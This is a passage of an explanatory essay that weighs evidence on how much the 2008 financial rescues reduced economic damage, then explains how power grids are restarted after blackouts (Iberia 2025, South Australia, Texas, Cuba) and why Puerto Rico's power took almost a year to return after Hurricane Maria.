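The model's equations also draw on little crisis experience. The one for bank capital uses data from 2000 to 2014, a period with a single American banking crisis. The one for market fear explains only 38% of the variation in the index, although much of the damage in the worst scenario depends on it. In the table for the interbank rate, three of the standard errors, which measure how uncertain each estimate is, are copies of those in the bank capital table. The estimate for emergency loans and guarantees has its own standard error and is statistically significant. But officials used these measures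 in only one crisis, so the estimate may also reflect other things that calmed the markets at the time.

Kling concluded that economists will never know what would have happened without the interventions. He is probably right about the exact number, and the 14% figure is an estimate rather than a measurement. But the claim that the rescue did little also relies on a model of an economy that nobody has observed. It is more useful to check whether other methods give similar answers.

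### Would officials have done nothing?

The economist Dean Baker (2010) objected to the comparison because, in its worst scenario, officials watch the economy collapse for years without trying anything unusual. He compared this to proving that people need chicken by assuming that those who don't eat it eat nothing at all. He proposed instead a scenario in which Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley go bankrupt, the FDIC takes over their banks, and the Federal Reserve then floods the system with cash.

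Blinder and Zandi later wrote that they too found it hard to imagine officials doing nothing, but that many critics had recommended it. This reply does not address Baker, who had recommended something else. Politicians can also change their minds quickly, as the House of Representatives did over TARP.

Baker's plan might have gone badly. After Lehman Brothers failed, its senior bonds fell to less than 9 cents on the dollar, clients in London could not reach their accounts, and fear spread to almost every firm that relied on short-term borrowing. All four of Baker's companies were larger than Lehman, and Congress did not create a procedure for winding up a whole financial group until 2010. But even a late or clumsy rescue would have reversed some of the damage. The 14% is an estimate of the loss with no response at all, which is greater than the loss from rejecting only the rescue that Congress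 passed.

The answer also depends on when the counting starts. Blinder and Zandi say officials helped turn a manageable problem into a panic by protecting the creditors of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008 and then letting Lehman fail in September. John Taylor (2009), in *Economic Policy and the Financial Crisis*, went further, arguing that government actions had largely caused the crisis, prolonged it and made it worse. In his view, very low interest rates fed the housing boom, and the Federal Reserve then mistook uncertainty about which banks held the bad mortgages for a shortage of cash.

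If John Taylor is right, the government's net contribution was much smaller than the damage it averted after September 2008, and perhaps negative. That matters for setting monetary policy in good years. Officials already facing a panic need to know how much a rescue would help from that point on, which is what Blinder and Zandi tried to estimate.

### A different model of the emergency loans

*The Great Escape?* (Del Negro, Eggertsson and colleagues, 2017) studied only the Federal Reserve's emergency lending and related purchases, using a newer kind of model. In their model, a financial crisis begins when private securities suddenly become hard to sell.

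Suppose a company owns $100 of securities and finds a good investment. Normally it can sell $30 of the securities at short notice. In a freeze that amount drops by 70%, roughly the size of the shock in the model, so the company can raise only $9. If the central bank had already swapped $10 of the company's securities for government bonds, which are always easy to sell, the company could raise $10 from the bonds and $8.10 from its remaining $90 of securities. It could then invest about twice as much, even though it would be no richer.

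Del Negro and colleagues chose the size of the freeze by measuring how much more investors would pay for assets that were easy to sell. They combined 18 market measures and estimated that this premium rose by about 1.8 percentage points after Lehman failed. They set the Federal Reserve's response at $1.4 trillion, or 10% of GDP, to match the growth of its actual lending and purchases.

Output in the model falls by 4.4% with the emergency lending and 5.8% without it, so the lending averts about a quarter of the decline. Output here means consumption and investment relative to their trend, so these figures are not directly comparable with Blinder and Zandi's. Actual output fell by 7.8% on the same measure. The freeze therefore explains a little over half of the recession, and the rest must have had other causes, such as households paying off their debts.

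The paper's title comes from a more extreme example, in which people expect interest rates to stay at zero for 20 quarters instead of six. Output then falls by almost 20% without the lending, and the lending prevents about half of that loss. On these assumptions, the Federal Reserve prevented a second Great Depression. But the smaller estimate has better support, because six quarters is near the midpoint between a survey of market participants and a forecast from an interest rate rule estimated on past data. Interest rates did stay near zero for about seven years, but in the model the damage depends on what people expect when the crisis begins.

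Both estimates depend on the assumptions that prices adjust slowly and that the Federal Reserve cannot cut its interest rate below zero. If people expect prices to fall by 2% a year, a loan at 0% costs them 2% in real terms, because they will repay it in dollars that buy more. The Federal Reserve cannot offset this with a lower rate, so people spend less. When Del Negro and colleagues let prices adjust freely, the emergency lending made almost no difference. When they let interest rates go below zero, output without the lending fell by only about half as much. A central bank that starts a crisis with interest rates at 5% may therefore gain less from emergency lending than estimated here, at least until it has used up its ordinary cuts.

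Del Negro and colleagues' model leaves out the FDIC's guarantees, so it probably understates the total effect of the rescue. It also leaves out the costs of intervening and any effect on how banks behave afterwards. They say that their results show only how much the lending helped in the short run, and that its effect on private incentives should be a priority for research.

This partly answers John Taylor's complaint about old models, since a newer kind also shows a substantial benefit, at least for lending. It supports the 14% figure less strongly, because the more plausible version shows a benefit of only 1.4 points from the lending alone.

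### What happened to the firms and states that got help

A third approach is to compare places or companies that received different amounts of help in the same crisis. In 2011 James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote did this for the 2009 stimulus. They used statistical methods to adjust for the fact that the hardest-hit states received more money, which would make the stimulus look useless in a simple comparison. According to Blinder and Zandi, Feyrer and Sacerdote found that education grants created hardly any jobs, while the rest of the stimulus created about as many as the large models predict. Timothy Conley and Bill Dupor found more government jobs but few or no extra private ones.

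These results concern the stimulus, so they cannot confirm the model's treatment of banks. To study bank rescues, Mariassunta Giannetti and Andrei Simonov (2013) compared the customers of Japanese banks that received new capital with similar companies elsewhere. The banks made larger loans after the rescue, and some of their customers invested more. But the customers did not create more jobs than comparable companies, and weak firms as well as strong ones got larger loans. Allen Berger and Raluca Roman (2017) found more encouraging results in the United States, where states whose banks relied more on TARP capital had more job creation and fewer bankruptcies.

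Regional comparisons use real outcomes, but they miss any benefit that all regions share. Suppose a rescue stops a national panic and raises output by 5% everywhere, and by another 1% in the states that received the most money. The comparison would find only the 1%. Regional evidence is therefore hard to use as a check on estimates for the whole economy, because stopping a panic is supposed to help even people whose banks needed nothing. The Mississippi study partly avoids this problem because one of the two regional Federal Reserve Banks refused to lend freely.

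### Why crises stayed costly after 1945

Governments and central banks became much readier to intervene after the Great Depression, so comparing crises before and after the Second World War gives a rough test of what intervention achieves. *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (Schularick and Taylor, 2012), which covers 14 countries from 1870 to 2008, found that central banks responded more aggressively to crises after 1945, but that the crises still led to large losses of output. *140 Years of Financial Crises* (Schularick, 2010) reached the same conclusion.

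The average cost of recognized crises can stay the same even when rescues work well, so a steady average doesn't show that intervention achieved little. Suppose five panics would cost 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of GDP without intervention, an average of 6%. A better central bank then stops the two mildest panics and reduces the damage from the others by a quarter. The remaining three cost 4.5%, 6% and 7.5%, which still average 6%. Total damage has fallen from 30% of GDP to 18%, but a historian who averages only the recognized crises would see no improvement.

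Banking has also grown. *The Great Leveraging* (Alan Taylor, 2012) finds that credit plays a larger part in advanced economies than ever before. If bank loans equal half of GDP and banks cut them by a tenth, borrowers lose credit worth 5% of GDP. If loans equal all of GDP, they lose 10%. A central bank could therefore have become twice as good at limiting the damage from a given banking shock without crises becoming any less costly.

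Large bank losses can also reduce lending and output without a panic. Bank shares often fall steeply before depositors start to run, which suggests that much of the damage is under way by then. An emergency loan may end the run, but the bank will still lend less until somebody replaces the capital it lost.

The number of interventions is a poor measure of how well officials handled a crisis. Metrick and Schmelzing count 137 between 1929 and 1933, including 71 in 1931, and the Depression was still a disaster. They count 172 in 2008. The kind of intervention changed more than the number. Before 1945, more than half of interventions were loans or changes to the rules, such as letting banks suspend withdrawals. Since 2000, more than a quarter have added capital to banks. If many banks in a severe crisis are insolvent, this change should have helped, although we cannot tell how much from their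 data.

### Do rescues let finance grow more dangerous?

Rescues may have contributed to the growth of banking. Creditors who expect a rescue lend to banks at lower interest rates, so banks borrow and lend more, and the next crisis is larger. Each rescue could then limit the damage from its own crisis while the total damage over a century stays the same or grows.

Metrick and Schmelzing find some evidence that banking trouble has increased over the long run. They estimate what share of the GDP of eight leading economies came from countries with a banking crisis or an intervention in a given year. That share averaged 1.7% in the late 17th century, 6.1% in the first half of the 18th, and 20.2% after the early 1970s, when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates ended.

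Metrick and Schmelzing's method probably exaggerates the recent part of this increase. A single qualifying intervention adds a country's entire GDP to that year's total, however small the bank. Outside the recognized crises, an intervention in a rich country since 1946 qualifies if it involved at least $50 million, with no adjustment for inflation. American prices rose about thirteenfold between 1946 and 2019, so smaller and smaller events have qualified. But they also include crises in which governments chose not to act, so the trend doesn't come only from governments becoming more willing to intervene.

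The decades just after the Second World War are evidence against blaming banking crises on backstops alone. The United States had deposit insurance and central banks stood ready to lend, yet countries with these backstops had almost no banking crises. Their governments also limited what banks could lend, what interest they could pay and how easily money could cross borders. Crises returned after governments relaxed many of these controls in the 1970s and 1980s. Backstops may therefore be much more dangerous when regulation is weak, as cross-country studies of deposit insurance also suggest.

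Blinder and Zandi accept that the 2008 rescues created moral hazard, but they think officials should weigh it against the damage from a present catastrophe. They also report that the price of insurance against default by the largest American financial firms averaged about 0.2% of the insured debt a year from 2004 to 2007 and more than 0.6% in 2015, which could mean that investors had become less confident of a rescue. This evidence is weak because, as Blinder and Zandi themselves say, investors were ignoring risks of every kind before the crisis.

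Moral hazard could cancel the benefit of rescues by making crises more frequent. If the financial measures reduce the fall in GDP from 6.5% to about 4%, crises of the same severity would have to become about 60% more frequent for the average loss over many years to be the same as with no rescue. If the right comparison is between 14% and 4%, they would have to become three and a half times as frequent. Nobody has measured the effect of rescues on the frequency of crises well enough to rule out a 60% increase, but the larger increase seems unlikely.

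### What lists of crises leave out

The IMF database of banking crises might seem to offer a better test, because it records both interventions and losses. But interventions help determine which events get onto the list. Laeven and Valencia require signs of serious distress, such as bank runs or heavy losses, together with major action by the authorities. Officials must have taken at least three of these six measures:

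- freezing deposits or closing the banks for a time
- nationalizing important banks
- spending at least 3% of GDP on restructuring banks
- lending banks more than 5% of their deposits and foreign debts, and more than twice the usual amount
- guaranteeing all of the banks' debts, or debts other than deposits
- buying bank assets worth at least 5% of GDP

Very severe losses are enough to qualify as a crisis without the second condition, policy intervention. Losses meet this standard if bad loans exceed 20% of all loans, if banks with at least 20% of the system's assets close, or if restructuring costs more than 5% of GDP. Laeven and Valencia added the intervention test partly because losses are hard to measure in many countries, and partly because policy can reduce, delay or move losses.

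The definition can exclude crises that officials contained early. The American banks that failed in the spring of 2023 held 2% of the country's deposits, and emergency lending peaked at about 1% of bank liabilities. Swiss lending to Credit Suisse reached 4.5% of the Swiss banking system's liabilities, just below the threshold, so neither country's 2023 rescue is on the list. If officials had waited until they needed to lend much more, guarantee other banks and nationalize some of them, 2023 would probably have counted as a systemic crisis.

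In the database, large interventions therefore accompany large losses. This would be true even if every intervention helped, because governments intervene more in worse crises and the database omits the quickest successes. Metrick and Schmelzing say the same problem prevents a straightforward test with their own data, which include many more of the possible successes.

The problem is less serious for identifying the worst damage on record, because the most destructive crises qualify for the list through their losses alone. But the list does not show how destructive the missing events could have become without an early rescue.

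The pandemic is the largest example. In 2020 and 2021 almost every country intervened to support its financial system, and the wave of banking crises many feared did not come. Metrick and Schmelzing, whose data end in 2019, expect to add more than a hundred countries to their list of possible crises when they include those years. Laeven and Valencia credit fast government support, flexible supervision and the extra capital banks had built up after 2008. Nobody has separated these effects, so it is unclear whether the rescues worked extremely well or stronger banks needed less rescuing.

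Laeven and Valencia also warn against blaming all of the recorded losses on the banks. The median four-year loss was 31.75% of a year's GDP in high-income countries and smaller elsewhere, but both figures may include the effects of other shocks. For example, oil prices fell sharply from late 2014, and banking crises followed in Angola, Azerbaijan and Chad, whose economies would have suffered even if their banks had been sound.

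Blinder and Zandi's yearly figures allow a rough comparison with these losses. In their worst scenario, the American economy produces $6.8 trillion less between 2009 and 2012 than it actually did, or about 46% of 2008 GDP. Removing only the financial measures makes the difference about 20%. The years and methods don't match exactly, but even the smaller figure is almost two-thirds of the median loss in a rich country's crisis. If that smaller figure is even roughly right, the losses on record are well below what a crisis in a rich country could cost without a rescue.

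## How is a power grid restarted after a total blackout?

Operators can start restoring a power grid after a total blackout in two ways. They can bring in electricity from a neighbouring grid that is still running, or they can carry out a black start, which uses no outside power.

### Why power plants need electricity

A large power plant needs electricity before it can produce any. In a gas-fired plant, a motor has to spin the turbine until the burning gas can keep it turning, and pumps have to move oil and cooling water. A coal plant also needs mills to crush the coal and fans to blow air into the boiler. These machines can draw several megawatts (MW), as much as a small town, which they normally take from the grid. Most wind and solar farms cannot start a dead grid either, because their electronics need the voltage of a live grid to follow.

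Hydroelectric plants need little power to start. A battery or a small diesel generator can run the controls and open the gates, and the water then turns the turbine. Some gas plants can also start without power from the grid because they have a diesel engine or a small turbine on site. Nuclear plants have diesel generators too, but they use them to keep the reactor cool after it shuts down.

### The steps of a black start

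A black start begins with one plant that can start without power from the grid. The plant may have sat idle for months, and a flat battery or a faulty diesel engine is enough to keep it from starting.

Operators then connect a chain of lines from this plant to a larger one, so that the larger plant can run its pumps and motors. A long high-voltage line with little demand at the far end pushes the voltage up, and a small generator can only partly hold it down. Switching on a large transformer also causes a brief surge of current. Either problem can trigger the equipment's safety devices, which cut power to the lines again.

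Next, operators add demand in small blocks. The speed of the generators sets the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, and each new block slows them down until the plant produces more power. Suppose a 200 MW unit is running alone, and its spinning parts store as much energy as it produces in four seconds at full output. If operators connect 10 MW of demand, the frequency starts to fall by about 0.3 hertz a second. Spanish generators have to stay connected down to 47.5 hertz, according to the Spanish government's report on the country's 2025 blackout. The plant has about eight seconds to respond before the frequency reaches that limit, or 1.6 seconds if operators connect 50 MW instead.

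Operators cannot be sure how much power a block of customers will draw when it is reconnected. After several hours without electricity, fridges, heaters and air conditioners all start at once, and a district can briefly need twice its usual supply. Too little demand is also a problem, since a large thermal plant cannot run steadily at a small fraction of its full output.

Operators usually build several of these small grids, called islands, in different regions at the same time. If one collapses, the others survive. Before closing the switch that joins two islands, operators must match their voltage, their frequency and the timing of their alternating current, because a bad match can damage generators. Each connection makes the rest of the work easier because added demand lowers the frequency of a larger island more slowly. In an island with 5,000 MW of similar plants running, adding a 50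 MW block of demand lowers the frequency 1/25 as fast as in an island with 200 MW.

### Spain and Portugal in 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its expert panel's final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, in March 2026. The report attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control. As voltage rose in Spain, generators disconnected. Many had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher. Automatic systems cut off demand as designed, but they are meant to correct power shortages, and the Spanish government thinks they may have raised the voltage further.

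The collapse did little damage to lines and plants, so it is a good example of how long a restart takes when the equipment is intact. The times below come mainly from ENTSO-E (2025) and the Spanish government.

| Spanish time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | France sends power over a first line to the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Morocco sends power to southern Spain |
| 15:14 | The first thermal plant in Spain joins the grid |
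| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed |
| 18:36 | Spain sends power over a first line to Portugal |
| 19:53 | Operators join the Basque and Catalan islands |
| about 23:00 | Half of Spanish demand has power again |
| 00:22 | Portugal's high-voltage grid is complete |
| about 04:00 | Spain's high-voltage grid is complete |

Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025) report in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* that France supplied up to 2,000 MW and Morocco 900 MW. Together, these imports equalled only about a ninth of the demand Spain had lost, which the trade site Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW. But operators used the imported power to start gas plants, whose output rose to roughly 12,000 MW. Reservoir and pumped-storage hydro plants supplied much of the rest. Spain's nuclear plants took no part in the restart.

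Spain built its three main islands from these foreign links, two from France and one from Morocco. Self-starting hydro plants were supposed to create others, and Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) counts eight black-start islands in operation by 15:30. However, Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report, says attempts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, so operators had to power those areas from neighbouring ones. The Spanish government found that several plants legally required to start on their own could not run steadily until they received voltage from elsewhere. The supply from Morocco also failed at 14:34, and operators had to restart the southern island.

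Portugal could not draw power from a live grid, because its only neighbour, Spain, was also blacked out. It relied on two plants, the 990 MW Tapada do Outeiro gas plant in the north and the 159 MW Castelo de Bode hydro plant further south. At 12:35 and 12:43, the grid operator asked them to start, according to PAC World, an engineering magazine. After several failed attempts, they created their first islands more than three and a half hours later.

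According to the final report, restoring the high-voltage grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, though some customers waited longer for power. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00 the next morning, eighteen and a half hours after the collapse.

Equipment that failed along with the grid caused part of the delay. Distribution companies and power plants lost their voice communications, although the national grid operators kept theirs. Some distribution companies could not operate their substations remotely and had to send crews by road. Small solar installations, which operators could not monitor or control, also made some of the islands unstable.

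The expert panel recommended realistic tests every three years to check that plants can start without outside power (a black start) and then supply an isolated part of the grid, using hydro pumps or batteries as the demand. Digital Substation adds that plants should repeat the tests after significant changes to their voltage control or protection systems. The panel also recommended that grid operators, distribution companies and power plants train together at least every three years and be able to communicate for 24 hours without public networks. These recommendations are voluntary. European Union rules from 2017 already required contracted plants to test their black start every three years, so the main change would be more realistic tests.

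### South Australia in 2016

On 28 September 2016 a storm brought down transmission lines in South Australia. Several wind farms then cut their output, the line from neighbouring Victoria overloaded and disconnected, and the whole state lost power at 16:18. The national market operator, AEMO, had contracts with two gas plants that were supposed to be able to start without power from the grid.

Neither Quarantine nor Mintaro worked as planned. At Quarantine, near Adelaide, a small turbine started but could not start the larger one because of the order in which operators had switched the equipment. At Mintaro, the diesel generator for starting the turbine broke down. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Black System Event Compliance Report* notes that AEMO would not have called on Mintaro that day. The regulator also found no specific breach of the rules in the restoration, so a restart plant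 can evidently fail even when everyone follows them. AEMO's final report called for better testing of restart services, according to InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017).

Power from Victoria restarted the state's grid instead. The first customers had electricity by 19:00, and by around midnight operators had restored 80 to 90% of the demand that the surviving lines could serve. The rest took until 11 October because crews had to find ways around the fallen lines, which no restart plant could replace.

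### Texas in 2021

In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment across Texas. Early on 15 February the frequency of the state's grid, normally 60 hertz, stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, many generators would have disconnected to avoid damage, which could have brought down the whole grid. ERCOT, the grid operator, ordered local companies to cut off customers, and the frequency recovered. Cutting demand worked in Texas, though it could not in Spain, because the Texas grid was short of power.

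The cuts made to rescue the grid reached 20,000 MW. About 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, many for days, and state officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

If the grid had collapsed, ERCOT would have depended on 28 generating units contracted to restart it, and more than half of them broke down or lost output at some point during the storm. The Texas grid can import only about 1,200 MW from other grids, compared with the almost 70,000 MW it had been supplying the evening before. Some of the equipment that delivers gas to power plants ran on grid electricity, so a blackout would have reduced the fuel available to restart the grid.

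ERCOT officials said afterwards that a total blackout could have lasted weeks or even months. This estimate is hypothetical, and ERCOT had good reason to stress the danger of a total blackout because it had just cut off power to millions of people. Several days without power seems very plausible, since the restart units would have faced the same cold and fuel shortages as the other plants. But the freeze eased within a week, so an outage of months would probably have required serious equipment damage or repeated failed restarts.

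### Cuba's repeated restarts

Cuba's entire grid collapsed at least five times between October 2024 and September 2025. To restart it, engineers use small diesel and fuel oil generators to power small local grids, called islands, and then send power from these to the large plants. In October 2024 the grid collapsed more than once while they were rebuilding it, and restoring it took about four days.

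After each restart, Cuba's grid still could not meet demand. The large oil-fired plants are old and break down often, and the government cannot afford enough fuel. The day before the October 2024 collapse, the country lacked about half the electricity it needed at peak hours. With no spare capacity to cover the failure of another large plant, the grid is always close to another collapse. A black start does little to fix these problems, just as an emergency loan does not make an insolvent bank solvent.

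### Paying for readiness and testing it

Plants earn nothing in an ordinary year from being able to start without power from the grid, known as black start, so somebody has to require this ability or pay for it. Spain makes the service compulsory for certain plants. Portugal keeps Tapada do Outeiro out of the electricity market as a reserve, and after the blackout its government decided to raise the number of black-start plants from two to four. Australia, Britain and Texas pay plants under contract. Both approaches have failed in practice, the legal requirement in Spain and the contracts in South Australia.

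Regular tests help, but they may not reproduce the conditions of a real restart. American reliability standards require each restart unit to be tested at least once every three years to confirm that it can start without the grid. A plant that passes on a mild day, with plenty of gas in the pipeline, may still fail in a freeze. A test that only starts the generator also leaves out the harder steps, such as energizing a long transmission line or taking on a town's demand.

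Britain has set a standard for the whole restoration as well as for individual plants. By 31 December 2026, its system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all demand within five days. To meet this standard, the operator has sought contracts with smaller plants on local networks as well as large power stations.

Spain's national figures would have met the British targets, since it restored half of demand in about ten and a half hours and nearly all of it within 19 hours. But Spain had alternating-current lines from France that could energize its dead grid immediately. All of Britain's links to other countries are direct-current cables, and the older converter stations on such cables need a live grid at both ends. British operators can test single plants and simulate the rest, but they won't black out a region to test the full plan.

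### How much time does black start save?

Black-start plants make the least difference when a neighbouring grid can supply power immediately. In South Australia, the contracted black-start plants contributed almost nothing, but power from Victoria restored most of the demand that could be reconnected in under eight hours. In Spain, the first line from France was live 11 minutes after the collapse, before most black-start plants could have supplied any power.

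Portugal's restart allows a rough estimate of the value of black-start plants. The first Portuguese island was running 2 hours and 25 minutes before power arrived from Spain. Suppose the whole Portuguese restoration would have happened that much later without black-start plants. Portugal had lost 5,900 MW of demand, so its customers would have gone without about 14,000 more megawatt-hours of electricity. If they valued each megawatt-hour at €10,000, the plants saved them roughly €140 million. If such a blackout happened once every 20 years, the plants would be worth about €7 million a year.

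This probably overstates what the plants achieved, because their islands were small at first and power from Spain would have sped up a later start. But Portugal would have gained another two and a half hours if the first island had been running within an hour of the first request, so making the existing plants reliable would have been worth about as much as having them.

A grid's own restart units are much more valuable when no neighbour can help. In a total blackout, Texas would have had to rely mainly on its own units, or wait for an improvised restart using mobile generators and the few links to other grids. If Spain's blackout had spread through France and Morocco, its restart would have depended on its own hydro plants, several of which could not run steadily by themselves.

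## Why did Puerto Rico's power take almost a year to return after Hurricane Maria?

Hurricane Maria left Puerto Rico, a US territory of 3.3 million people in the Caribbean, with hardly any grid to restart. The storm struck on 20 September 2017 and cut off every customer. The last of them got power back almost 11 months later, on 15 August 2018, after the longest blackout in American history. Spain reconnected nearly all of its customers within 19 hours in 2025 because its lines and power plants were intact.

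### How fast the power came back

Until January, the utility could not estimate how many customers had power. The figures below come from *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

| Date | Days since landfall | Customers with power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2017 | 0 | none |
| 3 January 2018 | 105 | 58% |
| 10 February | 143 | 75% |
| 7 March | 168 | 90% |
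| 3 April | 195 | 96% |
| 18 May | 240 | 99% |
| 15 August | 329 | 100% |

The percentages leave out buildings too badly damaged to reconnect safely. They also count customers on temporary generators, such as those on the islands of Vieques and Culebra, which had relied on an undersea cable.

If the utility reconnected people at a steady pace up to 3 January, its 1.5 million customers went without electricity for about 3.4 billion hours in total, or an average of 94 days each. The true figure is probably higher, because households in a Harvard survey reported an average of 84 days without power by the end of December, about 11 days more than they would have had at a steady pace. Those extra days would raise the total to nearly 3.8 billion hours. On either estimate, roughly four-fifths of the loss came before 3 January, so delays in the first weeks did far more harm than the slow final reconnections.

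### A destroyed grid with a bankrupt owner

Maria's winds of about 155 miles an hour brought down high-voltage transmission lines that often survive weaker hurricanes. Puerto Rico's largest power plants are in the south and most of its people live in the north, so electricity has to cross a mountain range. Many plants could still run, but they had no way to deliver their power.

The grid belonged to the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), a government-owned utility that owed about $9 billion and had entered a form of bankruptcy in July 2017. PREPA had cancelled its programme for cutting back trees near power lines because it was short of money. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the cancellation contributed to the destruction. The Congressional Research Service's *Puerto Rico—Status of Electric Power Recovery*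 reports that Hurricane Irma had already cut power to about 70% of customers two weeks earlier. Better maintenance would have reduced the damage, but nobody has worked out by how much.

Spare parts were also scarce. Maria was the third major hurricane to hit the United States in a month, and utilities in Texas and Florida were buying the same poles and transformers. Utilities could get some items only as fast as factories made them. PREPA had few materials in stock, and some of its equipment was not standard on the mainland.

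### The late call for help

American utilities normally recover from storms through mutual aid. Under standing agreements, utilities outside the damaged area send crews and trucks, and the utility that asked for them pays. The system resembles the old clearing houses, whose members agreed in advance how to support one another, but has the advantage that a hurricane rarely hits most members at once.

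PREPA did not ask for mutual aid at first. On 26 September it hired Whitefish Energy, a Montana company that had two full-time employees when the storm struck, under a contract worth up to $300 million. PREPA's head, Ricardo Ramos, said Whitefish had not demanded a large payment in advance. Also on 26 September, the federal government agreed to cover the full cost of emergency work, but it usually reimburses utilities after they have spent the money, and PREPA had little cash.

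Members of Congress attacked the high hourly rates in Whitefish's contract, and on 29 October the governor told PREPA to cancel it. Two days later, almost six weeks after landfall, PREPA asked the mainland utilities for help. They sent two experts on 3 November, but nobody had set up a command structure to manage large numbers of outside crews, and most of the crews did not arrive until January. Meanwhile, Whitefish stopped work, saying that PREPA owed it $83 million. PREPA's contractors employed 1,001 lineworkers on 17 November and 467 two weeks later.

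| Lineworkers in Puerto Rico | 3 November | 1 December | 5 January | 2 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREPA and its contractors | 1,344 | 1,446 | 1,570 | 1,633 |
| Army Corps of Engineers and its contractors | 491 | 1,096 | 1,680 | 3,077 |
| New York utilities and mutual aid | 0 | 332 | 281 | 1,246 |
| Total | 1,835 | 2,874 | 3,531 | 5,956 |

The workforce therefore reached its peak four and a half months after the storm, when 71% of customers already had power.

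If an immediate request for mutual aid had moved the whole recovery forward by six weeks, 58% of customers would have had power by 23 November. Assuming a steady pace of restoration, customers would have lost about 1 billion fewer hours of power, nearly a third of the total. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because crews can't rebuild lines without poles and cable, and many mainland crews were still working in Florida when Maria struck.

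### The Army Corps of Engineers

On 30 September FEMA put the Army Corps of Engineers in charge of federal grid repairs. The Corps often installs emergency generators after disasters, but it had never led a large grid restoration in the United States. It had no contract ready for the work and awarded its first two in mid-October. A rival bidder's legal challenge then delayed its attempt to bring in more lineworkers. FEMA officials told GAO that the Corps also took longer to buy supplies than a utility would, because it had to follow federal purchasing rules.

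The Corps still supplied about half of the lineworkers at the peak, so giving it the job was better than leaving PREPA to cope alone. The weakness was in FEMA's planning. The agency had not expected the federal government to rebuild a grid, and its plans assumed a disaster would cut power to 73% of the island, according to Route Fifty's *FEMA Acknowledges Shortcomings In Puerto Rico Hurricane Response* (2018). In its after-action report, FEMA (2018) conceded that its structures were inadequate for working with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

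### Empty shelves and missing containers

FEMA had used its Caribbean warehouse in Puerto Rico to help the US Virgin Islands after Irma. HuffPost reports that FEMA had sent out 80% of the warehouse's stock. The Virginia Gazette (2018) reports that 90% of the water and most of the emergency meals were gone, and that FEMA had planned for one hurricane at a time. The warehouse had no cots or tarpaulins left when Maria arrived.

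Generators were also in short supply. Schwartz, writing for PBS, reports that FEMA had 695 in stock nationally and only 31 on the island three days after the storm. The Corps eventually installed more than 2,300; the previous record was 310, after Hurricane Katrina.

In *2017 Hurricane After-Action Report* (2025), a web page that answers press criticism, FEMA wrote that it had placed more supplies offshore before Maria struck and that they never ran out, although distributing them was difficult. The inspector general of FEMA's parent department found in *FEMA Mismanaged the Commodity Distribution Process* (DHS OIG, 2020) that FEMA lost track of about 38% of its shipments to Puerto Rico, worth some $257 million. FEMA had satellite trackers but did not use them. Goods that arrived took an average of 69 days to reach their final destination. Owen (2020), in *FEMA mismanaged Puerto Rico hurricane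 response shipments*, notes that only 19 of nearly 10,000 containers never turned up, so most of the supplies were late rather than lost.

These failures probably did little to delay repairs to the grid, since the containers held mainly food, water and blankets, but they made the months without power more dangerous. A year later, FEMA was storing 630 generators and 13.8 million litres of water in four new warehouses on the island.

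### How many people died

The official death toll started at 16, reached 64 in December 2017 and stayed there until late August 2018. It included only deaths that the authorities had formally linked to the storm, and many doctors did not know how to record such a link on a death certificate. *Passing Grade?*, by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, reports that Puerto Rico's government later acknowledged more than 1,400 deaths.

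Researchers at Harvard and other universities visited 3,299 randomly chosen households in early 2018 and asked who had died. The answers implied a death rate 62% higher than in the same months of 2016, or 4,645 extra deaths by the end of December. But the households reported only 38 deaths after the storm, so the margin of error ran from 793 to 8,498. Some news reports wrongly described 4,645 as a minimum.

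George Washington University's study, commissioned by Puerto Rico's government, used official records of every death. The researchers fitted a statistical model to deaths since 2010 to predict how many people would have died without the hurricane, allowing for age, sex and season. They also adjusted for the roughly 8% of residents who left after the storm, because a smaller population should have fewer deaths. They estimated 2,975 extra deaths from September to February (range 2,658 to 3,290). This is the better estimate, and the government adopted it as the official toll.

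Neither study shows how many of these people died because they had no electricity. The timing suggests that many did, since more than half of the extra deaths in George Washington University's study came after October, when wind and floodwater were no longer killing people. The Harvard team found that relatives blamed a third of deaths after the storm on delayed or interrupted medical care. Extra deaths were about 38% of the total in that survey, so interrupted care could explain most of them if the relatives were right. Nearly one household in ten had trouble using breathing equipment that needed electricity. But care also failed because roads were blocked, pharmacies had no medicine and doctors were absent. A quick repair of the grid would have solved only some of these problems.

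### Florida and the Virgin Islands

Hurricane Irma cut power to about 4.4 million customers of Florida Power & Light, the state's largest utility, on 10 September 2017. The company reconnected them all within ten days. It had spent nearly $3 billion strengthening its grid over the previous decade, and it assembled about 28,000 workers, many of them in place before the storm arrived. That was one worker for every 160 customers without power. Six weeks after Maria, Puerto Rico had one lineworker for every 800 customers, although the Florida figure also includes tree cutters and support staff.

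Restoring power took ten days in Florida after Hurricane Irma and 11 months in Puerto Rico after Maria, but most of that difference cannot be due to the response. Irma had weakened by the time it reached most of the Florida utility's customers, and few of the utility's transmission towers fell. Repair crews and equipment from other states could also reach Florida by road, but not Puerto Rico.

The US Virgin Islands are a fairer comparison. They are also remote, their utility was insolvent, and Hurricanes Irma and Maria damaged more than 90% of their overhead lines. They restored power to 90% of customers by 25 December and to the rest by 8 March. Puerto Rico reached 90% about ten weeks after the Virgin Islands did and took another five months to restore the rest. Federal power crews were preparing to go to the Virgin Islands within a week of Irma, whereas Puerto Rico did not receive substantial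 outside help until November.

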